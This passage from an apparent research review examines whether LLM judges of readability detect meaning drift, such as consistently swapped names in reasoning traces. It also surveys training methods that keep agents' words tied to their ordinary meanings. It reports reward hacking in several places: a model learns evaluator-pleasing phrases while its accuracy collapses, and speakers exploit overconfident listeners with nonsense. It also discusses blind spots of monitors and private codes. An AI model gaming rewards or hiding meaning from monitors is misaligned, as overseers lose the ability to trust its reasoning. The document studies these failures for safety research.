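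Anand and colleagues separate fluency from accuracy most explicitly: "A factually wrong sentence can still be fluent if it reads smoothly." This is a reasonable definition of fluency, and they used a separate prompt for relevance.

Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, divide errors in summaries the same way. They count wrong tenses, wrong prepositions, misspellings and jumbled order as readability errors. They count swapped names, changed numbers and pronouns that refer to the wrong person as errors of adequacy, which covers whether a summary is true to its article. Swapping two people's names therefore doesn't make a text less readable under this classification.

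### Judges that lack the facts

If the judge's prompt includes an instruction to ignore truth, a developer can easily change it. But if the judge doesn't have the facts that the message is about, neither better instructions nor a more capable judge will help.

Suppose a judge repeatedly receives the message "Maria owes David $2,000" with no other information, and the message is true half the time. Since its input is always the same, it flags the message as false with the same probability f whether or not it is true. It therefore catches a share f of the false messages and correctly passes a share 1 − f of the true ones. The average of these two shares, called balanced accuracy, is

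(f + 1 − f) / 2 = 0.5

This is the score of a judge that guesses.

Real errors are often easier to spot, because a false statement may contradict common knowledge or another part of the text. To measure how much this helps, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had three LLM judges look for errors in text that was supposed to follow a source, with and without the source. On one collection of labeled errors, balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but every judge did far worse without the source than any judge did with it.

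In one of their cases, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't give enough information. A judge found nothing wrong with this cautious answer in three separate runs without the passages, but when it was also given the passages, it pointed out that one of them included a price range per square foot.

The errors in this experiment were mostly ones that human annotators had found in machine-written text. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) describes a way to plant errors that is closer to the case of Maria and David. A language model picks a fact that a human-written answer depends on, such as a name, and changes it in every source passage that mentions it. The answer stays the same but is now wrong. A judge that receives only the answer cannot distinguish the two cases, so any difference in its scores must be noise. The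 test set includes 103 of these entity substitutions, 93 of which passed validation.

### Four sentences with two people exchanged

Suppose a model gets this problem: Maria sells David a car for $3,000, and David pays $1,000 at once and promises the rest next month. How much is still unpaid? The model writes:

"David sold Maria a car for $3,000. She paid him $1,000 on the day of the sale, so she still owes him $2,000. He expects her to pay it next month."

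The final answer, $2,000, is correct. Emmons and colleagues grade only traces that lead to correct answers, so this one would qualify. A person can follow every sentence, so the trace scores 4 for legibility. It also contains the calculation that leads from the price to the answer, so it should score 4 for coverage. The message would get 5 out of 5 on Anand and colleagues' fluency scale, and Wu and colleagues' judges should find none of it illegible.

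Emmons and colleagues' judge receives the problem, which names the real seller, so it could detect the swap. However, its instructions give it no reason to deduct points. The judge in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* receives only the message, so it could not detect the swap.

| The judge receives | Asked whether the text is readable | Asked whether the text is accurate |
|---|---|---|
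| The message | Full marks | Can only guess |
| The message and the problem | Full marks | Can find an error in every sentence |

To find the errors, a judge would have to check who does what in each sentence against the problem. The text misidentifies the seller, the person who paid, the person who owes money and the person waiting for it. The prices, the subtraction and the timing are correct. A check that looked only for the right names and numbers would find them all and miss the errors.

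The swap is hard to detect because it is consistent. If only the third sentence swapped the names, a judge that hadn't been given the problem could still notice that the seller now owed the buyer money. A speaker that always uses a word in the same wrong sense therefore gives a judge fewer clues than one that makes occasional mistakes.

### Planted errors in fluent text

LLM judges give lower scores for some changes that leave the grammar intact. Emmons and colleagues tested theirs on real traces they had damaged in several ways, including replacing words with random ones while keeping the sentence structure. The average legibility score fell from nearly 100% of the maximum to between 0 and 50%, depending on the damage. A likelihood reward might also penalize random words. The researchers didn't test replacements that made sense in context, such as swapping one person's name for another's.

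Researchers have planted errors of that kind in good answers to see how often judges miss them. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni et al., 2024) has one of the larger collections, with 2,400 altered answers in 22 categories. An error counts as detected if the judge lowers its score or mentions the error in its explanation.

In one set of results, the judge missed 9% of the changes that made a text less coherent but 47% of the 87 wrong entities. In another set, the judge missed 48% of the wrong entities. These figures count an error as caught even if the judge mentioned it only in its explanation, which wouldn't affect a reward. Based on the score alone, the judges missed 44 of the 87 wrong entities (51%) in one set and 57 (66%) in the other.

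Judges did much better when given a correct reference answer. One gave none of the 87 answers full marks, and another gave full marks to only 7. But the deductions were often small. The first judge, which caught every wrong entity, still gave 50 of the answers 9 out of 10.

*LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024) shows that even direct comparison was difficult for leading models of that time. The judges received pairs of Korean answers, one of which had a planted factual error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the answer without the error 68.5% of the time and GPT-4o 66.7%, where guessing would score 50%. Only 54 answers were left after exclusions, so the two models differ by one answer, which is too few to rank them. Both models are now old, and newer ones should do better on facts they know.

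In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) tested whether scores fall as errors accumulate. They wrote a correct answer to each question, then four increasingly false versions that were still fluent. In an example about American independence, the date changes from July 4, 1776 to August 5, 1776, then to 1781, and in the last version the colonies free themselves from Spanish rule. Scores from a language model that judged the whole answer tracked the errors less well than scores from splitting the answer into claims and comparing each with a reference. In the car example, the claim-by-claim method would check "David sold Maria a car" separately, so the correct arithmetic couldn't make up for that error.

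A judge given a reference answer may still fail to grade by it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the correct entity in reference answers with a random one, then had judges grade answers against the altered references. In one case, the altered reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The answer being graded matched it, but the judge rejected the answer because the real enemy is Shere Khan. GPT-4.1's grading accuracy fell from 98.3% with the original references to 71.1% with the altered ones on one set of questions, and from 97.8% to 56.7% on a set of science questions.

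It is usually good for a judge to resist a false reference. But when a message describes an invented scene or an unusual event, the same tendency could lead the judge to favor what is usually true over what the record shows. The names in the car example would not cause this conflict, because nobody knows beforehand which of the two sold the car.

Vasava and Jiang's results suggest that a judge given the source can penalize entity swaps heavily when it detects them. They gave two small judging models news articles with correct and altered summaries. On a scale of 1 to 5, one model typically gave summaries with a swapped entity a 2, and the other gave them a 1. The first model gave summaries with a wrong tense a 4. However, the researchers kept only pairs in which the error had changed the rating, so these figures don't show how many swaps the judges missed.

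### How stable the scores are

A readability score can also make a model seem less readable than it is. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) graded the legibility of traces from 14 models. Several, including DeepSeek-R1, often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning but then wrote a clear final response. Claude models were more legible. When Jose cut the traces off at a legibility threshold, accuracy fell by 53%, although the cut also removed any clear reasoning that came later.

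In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the DeepSeek-R1 experiment with Jose's code. The questions came from the same set of 100 hard science problems. The model attempted each one three times, and GPT-4o again graded the traces. The main difference was the company that hosted the model.

| | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.30 | 2.28 |
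| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Both hosts appear to have used the same reduced numerical precision, so precision probably doesn't explain the difference. The new host's model also answered more questions correctly, especially those on which the original traces had been hard to read. This suggests that much of the gibberish came from the original host's faulty setup of the model. Jose, who posts as Jozdien, found the argument convincing and agreed that the evidence didn't support some of the paper's claims. Jose still thought that illegible text might help a model reason, even if clear text would help it more.

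The rerun shows that a score reported for "DeepSeek-R1" may partly measure how someone ran the model. It doesn't show that the judge was unreliable, because the traces had changed and the judge gave the clearer ones better scores. With Emmons and colleagues' prompt, DeepSeek-R1 got 99.2% of the maximum legibility score. That fits the rerun better than the original result, although they used different questions and graded only traces with correct answers.

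Scores can also change when the text stays the same. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that LLM judges often gave the same text different ratings when they graded it again. Averages over many traces are steadier. When Emmons and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, its average for each model varied by only about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points across five runs. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Flash had a larger effect, lowering one model's average from 97.3% to 93.6%, but the five models kept the same order.

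*What counts as illegible reasoning?* also reports difficulty reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and discusses the limits of using LLM judges to detect it. Part of the difficulty is that "illegible" can mean gibberish, a foreign language, or reasoning that is merely hard to follow. Jose acknowledged feedback that the grader had scored some of the merely hard-to-follow traces too high. These problems have little to do with meaning drift, since even a perfectly consistent judge would give the message about Maria and David the same high score every time.

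### What a reader can do with the text

A researcher can have a reader use a text and see whether they succeed, instead of asking for an opinion about it. Sullivan and Koller had other models guess an answer from part of a trace. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, ran this kind of test on a much larger scale, with 84,396 traces from 12 reasoning models.

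They cut each trace at many points and gave the opening part to a much weaker model, which continued the reasoning and answered the question. The main score is the weak model's average accuracy across the cut-off points. A trace scores well if it helps the weak model early, but poorly if it skips steps that only a stronger model could fill in. The problems covered mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from law school admission tests.

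The most accurate reasoning model, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th out of 12 on this score, and DeepSeek-R1 came third. Under Emmons and colleagues' rubric, the two models had almost the same legibility scores, 99.7% and 99.2%. Across all 12 models, the more accurate ones tended to help weak readers somewhat less (a correlation of −0.39). The two methods used different problems and were designed around different readers, since Emmons and colleagues were estimating what a person could follow. Still, traces with nearly perfect legibility scores can differ widely in how much they help a weaker reader.

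A trace could also help simply by giving away the answer. To check, Roytburg and colleagues ranked the models again using only the part of each trace before the correct answer first appeared. The new rankings agreed well with the old ones (average correlation 0.84). Longer traces tended to help more, but adjusting for length also left the ranking largely intact (0.73).

The score was also useful for monitoring, at least in mathematics. The researchers planted wrong answers in traces and asked a weak model to flag the wrong traces. The more a model's traces had helped weak readers, the more often the weak monitor was right when it flagged one (a correlation of 0.90). For the science questions, the relationship disappeared after the researchers adjusted for length. They suggest the weak monitors didn't know enough science to check the facts.

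Common training rewards don't capture how much a trace helps weak readers. Roytburg and colleagues scored the traces with three reward models, networks trained to predict how good a response is. For individual traces, the correlation between those scores and the help to weak readers was close to zero.

A message is less likely to pass this kind of test on form alone, because the reader has to act on what the words mean. Someone who reads the four sentences about the car and is asked who owes money will wrongly say Maria, however smoothly the message reads. But if asked how much money is unpaid, they will answer correctly despite the exchanged names. Roytburg and colleagues tested their readers only on the answer to the original problem, so those readers could also miss an exchange that didn't affect the answer. The questions have to depend on the words whose meaning is in doubt.

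The reader must also have learned the language independently of the writer. Otherwise, like the co-trained listeners in the earlier games, it can learn that this writer calls the buyer "Maria" and the seller "David", and will then correctly say that David owes the money. Roytburg and colleagues avoided this by never training their weak readers on the traces.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues had already used a weaker reader in training in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). Roytburg and colleagues describe the game as training a weak verifier to reject bad solutions from a stronger, misaligned prover. To learn this, the verifier needs some indication of which solutions are wrong, and a readability judge has none.

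Since the verifier learns during the game, it could in principle pick up private habits, such as treating a certain odd phrase as a sign of a correct solution. The misaligned prover would then have an incentive to put that phrase in its wrong solutions, which would make the phrase useless as a signal. This gives some protection that two cooperating agents lack, but it doesn't guarantee that every word keeps its ordinary meaning. If both provers called the grooming fee "the cost of the dog", the phrase wouldn't help the verifier tell which solution was correct, and the verifier could learn to accept it.

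### Readability as a training reward

Suppose a developer trains a model on the reward

R = correctness + 0.1 × (legibility / 4)

With a correct answer, the message about Maria and David earns 1.1, the same as a version with the names the right way round. Gibberish followed by the correct answer earns 1.0. Training would therefore discourage gibberish but not swapped names. Random variation in the judge's scores wouldn't change this on average, because it is as likely to favor one version as the other.

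A judge that had the facts and checked for errors would add some pressure, though it could be weak. If it detected half of the exchanges and lowered the score by one point out of ten each time, the average loss at the same weight would be 0.005 per message.

This part of the argument is an inference from the prompts and from tests of judges, not a result from an experiment that rewarded a model for readability and then checked whether its words kept their meanings. Emmons and colleagues advise against training on their scores because of Goodhart's law, but they didn't test the effects of such training.

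Wu and colleagues came fairly close to such an experiment. They had a small language model edit correct mathematical solutions by deleting repetition, unreadable text and anything after the answer was settled, then trained the original model on the edited versions. For one model, this shortened solutions on a standard mathematics test from 2,138 to 1,514 tokens, while accuracy rose from 74.8% to 76.8%. In a separate analysis of another model, three LLM judges found less illegible text after the training.

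The editing model could only delete text, so it couldn't have replaced "the cost of the dog" with "the cost of the grooming". The judges' grades weren't used in training. Accurate final answers don't show that the words leading up to them had their usual meanings.

Kumar and colleagues found that feedback from a judge that lacks the relevant facts can make a text worse. A model wrote texts that had to meet certain requirements, then revised them using a judge's feedback. When the judge couldn't see the task, the share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%, and each further round made things worse. Telling the model to revise without any feedback raised the share to 87%, and giving it an accurate list of failures raised it to 90%.

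The same thing happened on a question-answering task where the judge saw the question but not the source, and the model's final answers were worse than its first ones. In both cases the judge was looking for errors and the model was revising its text without further training, so the result doesn't measure what a readability reward would do. But it shows that pressure from a judge without the facts can make a text less accurate, as well as leaving existing errors in place.

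## Training methods that hold words to their meanings

A developer can change how the agents learn from each other instead of grading their text. Researchers proposed three such methods in 2020 and 2021: letting only part of what a speaker learns carry over into later training, giving one listener several speakers with different tasks, and making a speaker satisfy many listeners at once. None needs the photographs that Lee and colleagues used for grounding in their translation game. In 2025 and 2026, other researchers tested related ideas on language models.

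### Seeded iterated learning

Iterated learning comes from research on how human languages evolve. Each generation learns the language from a limited number of examples produced by the one before. Irregular forms are hard to pick up from a few examples, so they tend to die out, while regular patterns survive. Lu and colleagues adapted the idea to preserve a language that already exists. Their method, seeded iterated learning, starts from a speaker and listener pretrained on human text, called the students, and repeats five steps:

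1. Copy both students. The copies are the teachers.
2. Train the two teachers together on the task.
3. Have the teacher speaker write a message for each training example, always choosing the most probable next word.
4. Train the student speaker briefly to imitate those messages.
5. Freeze the student speaker and train the student listener on the task with it.

In the translation game, the teachers trained for 4,000 steps per round, but the student speaker imitated for only 200. The student never received the task reward directly.

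Suppose the 4,000 steps raise the teacher's probability of writing "punk" for a child from 0 to 0.4, leaving "child" at 0.6. Because the teacher always writes its most probable word, the student's examples all contain "child", and the change disappears. If "punk" had reached 0.6, every example would contain it, and the student would learn it as a rule. By this reasoning, the method removes a new usage that is still less probable than the old one, but can entrench it once it becomes more probable. That fits a result from Lu and colleagues' toy game, where an intermediate length of teacher training worked best. They expected this because imitation constantly disrupts what the agents learn from the task if teacher training is short, and the teacher has already drifted if it is long.

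Nothing in the five steps favors English over a swapped code. If both students began with "red" and "blue" exchanged, the teacher would write swapped messages and the student would copy them. The messages stay in English because the first student starts with it and each later student stays close to the one before. Lu and colleagues cite a proof that idealized learners can stay near the original language through iterated learning under such conditions, but caution that neural networks may not meet the proof's assumptions.

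The toy game has 3,125 objects, each with five properties, and each property can take five values. Every value has one correct word, so the researchers could count wrong words. They pretrained the agents on only 10 objects, because with more objects the agents learned the language perfectly and there was no drift to study. After pretraining, the speaker chose about 65% of its words correctly, and the listener recovered about 65% of the properties.

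Training on the task raised both figures, with or without practice on the 10 labeled objects. But in both cases the listener ended up recovering more properties than the speaker named correctly, so some wrong words still led the listener to the right property. Seeded iterated learning finished well ahead on both figures. When the student imitated the teacher's full probabilities instead of its most probable messages, long imitation made the language worse. This is what we would expect from the "punk" example, since full probabilities pass on half-finished changes.

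The table shows results from the translation game. The last column shows how often an image scorer, given the English message, picked the right photograph out of 20.

| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU | Photograph found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 15.68 | 29.39 | 21.9% |
| Listener trained, speaker frozen | 22.02 | 29.39 | 21.9% |
| Task reward only | 27.11 | 14.50 | 9.7% |
| Task and human translations, weight 0.1 | 27.43 | 19.16 | 13.6% |
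| Task and human translations, weight 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 | 23.7% |
| Task and human translations, weight 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.40 | 21.7% |

Seeded iterated learning produced the best German without lowering the English score, and it drifted less than the likelihood reward that Lu and colleagues tried in the same game. Its lead over a simpler method, practice on human translations, is modest. With a weight of 1, the simpler method came within a point on German and did slightly better on English and on photographs. People shown the French sentence preferred the messages from seeded iterated learning in 63% of comparisons between the two, but there were too few comparisons to rule out chance (p = 0.15).

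The method also has to keep running. When the researchers stopped it after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary training, the English score fell sharply while the German score kept improving. The reward had not changed, so the pressure to drift remained. Rare words also caused errors. For a man in a harness climbing a rock wall, the speaker wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad".

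### Putting human translations back

Unlike seeded iterated learning, practice on human translations gives the speaker paired examples, so a speaker that writes "blue" for the French "rouge" does worse on every example containing that word. This directly removes the speaker's freedom to relabel words. But in the follow-up experiment, speakers trained this way suddenly lost their English after about 150,000 steps.

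To find out why, Lu and colleagues compared the directions in which the two objectives pushed the speaker's parameters. They used the cosine of the angle between the directions, which is 1 when they agree and −1 when they are opposite. The cosine hovered around zero early in training and began to turn negative when the English collapsed. They suspect a mismatch between the two sources of text, since the human translations came from talks and the game used photo captions, but they say they don't know exactly how the conflict leads to drift.

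Seeded iterated learning had a different weakness. Its speakers assigned human translations a much lower probability than did speakers that had kept training on those translations. A speaker can write sentences that have high probability under a language model and still predict poorly how a person would translate the same French text.

The supervised version of the method addresses both problems. The teacher trains on

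task loss + α × loss on human translations

and the student, as before, only imitates the teacher. Human text therefore influences each round, but the student never has to follow two conflicting objectives at once. Over five random seeds, the German scores were similar to those of the other methods, the late collapse did not occur, and the English BLEU at the end was the highest of all. The fit to human translations improved but still fell short of direct practice. Lu and colleagues also tried mixing human translations into the student's examples. This was very sensitive to the proportions and did worse even at its best.

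### Several tasks for one listener

Jacob and colleagues changed the number of tasks rather than the speaker's text. In their two-button game with a single task, a listener that starts out reading English correctly 70% of the time switches to the opposite reading if its speaker starts out using English correctly 20% of the time.

Now add a second speaker whose game has the buttons reversed, so that the triangle calls for blue instead of red. Both speakers send messages to the same listener, which isn't told which game it is playing. Let s₁ be the first speaker's probability of sending "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square, s₂ the same probability for the second speaker, and l the probability that the listener pushes the button named. If everyone uses English, s₁ is 1, s₂ is 0 and l is 1. The average chance of success works out to

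½ + ½ (s₁ − s₂)(2l − 1)

Jacob and colleagues assume that the two speakers start out identical, so s₁ − s₂ is zero and l does not change at first. If l is above one half, though, success improves as s₁ rises and s₂ falls, so training makes the difference positive, which in turn raises l. They prove that a listener that starts above one half always ends up with English, whatever habits the speakers began with.

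In the example, both speakers start at 0.2. The first chooses the wrong message 80% of the time, but the second, whose game is reversed, chooses the right one 80% of the time. Their influences on the listener cancel out until both speakers have adjusted to the listener.

The theorem rules out the starting points that lead to drift, but the swapped solution still exists. If s₁ is 0, s₂ is 1 and l is 0, the formula again gives a success rate of 1. All three agents have swapped the two messages, and changing back would not raise the success rate in either game. The theorem also depends on the assumption that the speakers are identical. If each speaker started out wrong 80% of the time in its own game and the listener read English correctly 70% of the time, the same equations would lead all three agents to the swapped solution. Like the earlier theorem, this one covers only agents with a single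 adjustable number each.

The strategy game, in which an instructor writes subgoals and an executor carries them out, is a more realistic test. Jacob and colleagues wrote several sets of rules that changed how much damage each type of unit does to the others. They gave each set its own instructor and trained one shared executor on three sets at once. Building spearmen when told to build swordmen helps under the original rules. Under one of the other sets, swordmen can damage dragons and spearmen can't, so the same habit should lose games.

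The researchers then paired executors with instructors they had never trained with. One instructor had learned only from people's games, and the others had each trained on a set of rules new to the executor. The table gives the percentage of games won.

| Instructor | Executor trained on one set of rules | The same, with three times the practice | Executor trained on three sets |
|---|---|---|---|
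| Learned only from people | 48.4 | 59.2 | 60.7 |
| Trained on rules D | 74.8 | 85.9 | 88.3 |
| Trained on rules E | 57.5 | 68.7 | 72.9 |
| Trained on rules F | 73.2 | 83.8 | 87.3 |

The shared executor's win rate is 1.5 to 4.2 points higher than that of an executor with the same total practice. Each win rate comes from 2,000 games, so the smallest of these differences could easily be due to chance. The shared executor's lead over the executor in the first column is much larger, but it had played three times as many games in total.

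Better play also explains part of the shared executor's lead. Under the original rules, the shared executor won 76.5% of games with its own instructor, and its win rate fell by 15.8 points when paired with the instructor that had learned only from people. The executor trained on one set of rules won 65.7% with its own instructor and fell by 17.3 points after the same change. The drops are nearly equal, and some of each must come from the replacement instructor's weaker strategy.

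The units the executors built are more direct evidence. The summed probability of building the wrong unit was 2.98 after training on one set of rules and 1.98 after training on three. Training on several sets of rules therefore reduced the drift in unit names, but much of it may have remained.

### Many listeners that never adapt

A frozen listener may respond to nonsense as if it were a clear message. Wang, White and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate your listeners!*, studied this failure in a game with three pictures of colored shapes. They trained listeners on true captions, froze them, and trained speakers to raise the listeners' probability of choosing the target picture.

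When the speaker could use only the 15 tokens in the captions, it succeeded 90% of the time with its own listener and 80% with new listeners. When it could use about 51,000 tokens, it succeeded 94% of the time with its own listener but only 36% with new ones, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Only 1% of the tokens it then used came from the vocabulary of shapes and colors, and it described a red shape with strings such as "suppressed suppressed Mix".

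Wang and colleagues traced the problem to the listener's overconfidence. When a message was unlike anything in its training data, the single listener put nearly all its probability on one picture, when it should have spread it over all three. The speaker learned which strings produced that response.

Their remedy was to train up to 30 listeners separately, on different data and from different random starting points, and to reward the speaker according to their average:

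R = log [(L₁(t|m) + … + Lₙ(t|m)) / n]

where Lⱼ(t|m) is the probability that listener j gives the target t after receiving message m. Say a nonsense string gets 0.98 from one listener and 0.01 from each of two others, while "gray" gets 0.95 from all three. With the first listener alone, the nonsense earns −0.02 and "gray" earns −0.05, so the nonsense wins. With the average, the nonsense earns −1.10 and "gray" still earns −0.05. The listeners agree about "gray" because they all learned it from captions, and they disagree about the nonsense because none of them did.

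As the ensemble grew, the gap between the speaker's success with the training listeners and with new ones closed. With 30 listeners, 48.4% of the speaker's tokens came from the caption vocabulary. Imitating an ensemble by randomly switching off parts of one listener used less compute, but the imitation remained overconfident and didn't help.

The messages were still poor English. For a gray shape the speaker wrote "gray gray gray", which a readability judge would mark down but any listener can use. The drift in this experiment also produced odd strings that a likelihood reward alone might have prevented. Wang and colleagues didn't test swaps between ordinary words. Still, frozen listeners that had learned "red" from captions would pick the wrong picture if the speaker used it for blue. If the speaker relied on a private meaning, like that of "Mike has a hat", they could only guess.

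This protection depends on the listeners staying frozen. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), half the agents always spoke, the other half always listened, and all of them kept learning. They succeeded 95% of the time without a common language, because the listeners learned each speaker's own code. Agreement on symbol use was only 16%, compared with 74% when every agent took both roles. Even the more uniform language was the agents' own invention, so adding partners that can adapt doesn't by itself lead to English.

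### Sharing the work with a frozen language model

The nearest equivalent for reasoning models is to make a frozen partner use the trace while the model is still writing it. In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) had a "senior" model in training and a frozen "junior" model write each solution together, with a coin flip deciding which model wrote each word. The reward depended on whether the joint solution was correct, so the senior did better when the junior could continue from the senior's text.

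The senior was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on grade-school arithmetic, which taught it to put calculations in double angle brackets. The junior didn't use this notation. Within 20 updates, the share of the senior's answers containing it fell from 99% to 0%. Reinforcement learning without the junior left the share at 99%. The senior's accuracy dropped from 39% to 33%, still above the junior's 24%. When the junior worked in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian, the senior switched to that language within 80 updates.

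Brackets and languages are matters of form, so these results don't show that words kept their meanings. The training also raised the probability of every word in a successful solution, including the words the junior wrote, so some of the change may just be imitation.

Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, removed the imitation by updating the senior only on its own words. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the junior, and compared tandem training with a KL penalty toward that copy. The scores below are the percentages of problems solved within four attempts. For the third column, the two models took turns writing steps. The last column gives the junior's cross-entropy on the senior's reasoning, which is lower when the junior predicts the words better.

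| Training | Senior alone | Senior and junior | Junior's cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 55.6 | 52.4 | 0.129 |
| With KL penalty, weight 0.001 | 55.2 | 52.1 | 0.131 |
| With KL penalty, weight 0.1 | 50.2 | 49.2 | 0.114 |
| Tandem training | 54.9 | 54.7 | 0.118 |

The tandem-trained senior kept 99.8% of its score when the junior joined in, compared with 94.3% after ordinary training. The standard errors are about two points, so differences between neighboring scores are uncertain, although all the models attempted the same problems. The stronger KL penalty produced the most predictable reasoning but the lowest joint score, so making the words likely under the junior's distribution evidently did not guarantee that they were useful to it.

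Jiao and colleagues point out that joint success doesn't prove that the junior understood what it read. It may have corrected a mistake or worked out the answer for itself. In the trace where a model called a $100 grooming fee "the cost of the dog", a junior that also had the problem in front of it could still subtract the 30% discount, and the odd phrase wouldn't affect the result. Tandem training discourages a private meaning only when it misleads the junior. West and colleagues also warn that private codes could emerge if both models were trained, and recommend more safeguards in that case.

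*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) also applies iterated learning to models of similar size. It trains two 7-billion-parameter models on text from the previous generation, restarting from the same base model each time. The setup has no listener or task reward, so it doesn't test whether seeded iterated learning prevents drift. Lu and colleagues had avoided such restarts because, in their game, returning to the pretrained model made the task score level off early.

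### Errors that every listener shares

All of these methods get the ordinary meanings of words from somewhere outside the task reward, and each can miss some kind of drift.

| Method | What it needs | Drift it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded iterated learning | Agents that already know English | Changes that become the teacher's most probable wording |
| Its supervised version | Paired human examples throughout training | Uses that the examples don't cover |
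| Several tasks | Varied tasks that share one vocabulary | A swap that every instructor and the executor adopt |
| Listener ensemble | Separately trained, frozen listeners | A misreading common to all of them |
| Tandem training | A frozen partner able to do the task | Odd phrases that don't mislead the partner |

An ensemble is only as good as its members are independent. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work this out for panels of judges that score text, and the same arithmetic applies to listeners. If each of J judges makes errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the average error is

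σ² [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

With 30 uncorrelated judges, the variance of their average score is 0.033σ². With a correlation of 0.3, it is 0.32σ², about what three independent judges would give. At that correlation, adding judges can never bring it below 0.3σ².

Disagreement among the judges doesn't reveal the errors they share. If every listener takes "punk" to mean a child, their responses are the same as they would be if "punk" did mean that. Afrin and Shihab prove the general point by adding an arbitrary amount to a text's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error, which leaves all the scores unchanged. The ambiguity is much the same as in the two-object game, where the words can be relabeled, and resolving it also takes information from outside the group.

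Using judges that were trained differently helps. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Some errors remained because every member made them. Sullivan and Koller report that reinforcement learning runs drift in different directions, which suggests that models from separate runs are unlikely to share a private code, though they may still share mistakes from similar training data.

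A model that trains against shared errors for a long time can learn to exploit them, as Rentschler and Roberts (2026) show in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They rewarded a 4-billion-parameter model according to how strongly an evaluator answered "Yes" when asked whether the model's solution to an arithmetic problem was correct. Accuracy first rose from about 30% to over 90%. Much later it collapsed while the reward kept rising, as the model learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

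Averaging over four evaluators made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse, because the model found wrong solutions that most of them accepted. One of the four was the model itself, still in training, so the evaluators were less independent than Wang and colleagues' listeners. Giving the evaluator the true answer worked much better. Accuracy stayed stable when the answer was included for 10% of the problems and declined only slightly when it was included for 1%. The experiment didn't test whether words kept their meanings, but a similar method for meaning would be to tell the listener or judge what the speaker was describing in a small share of messages.
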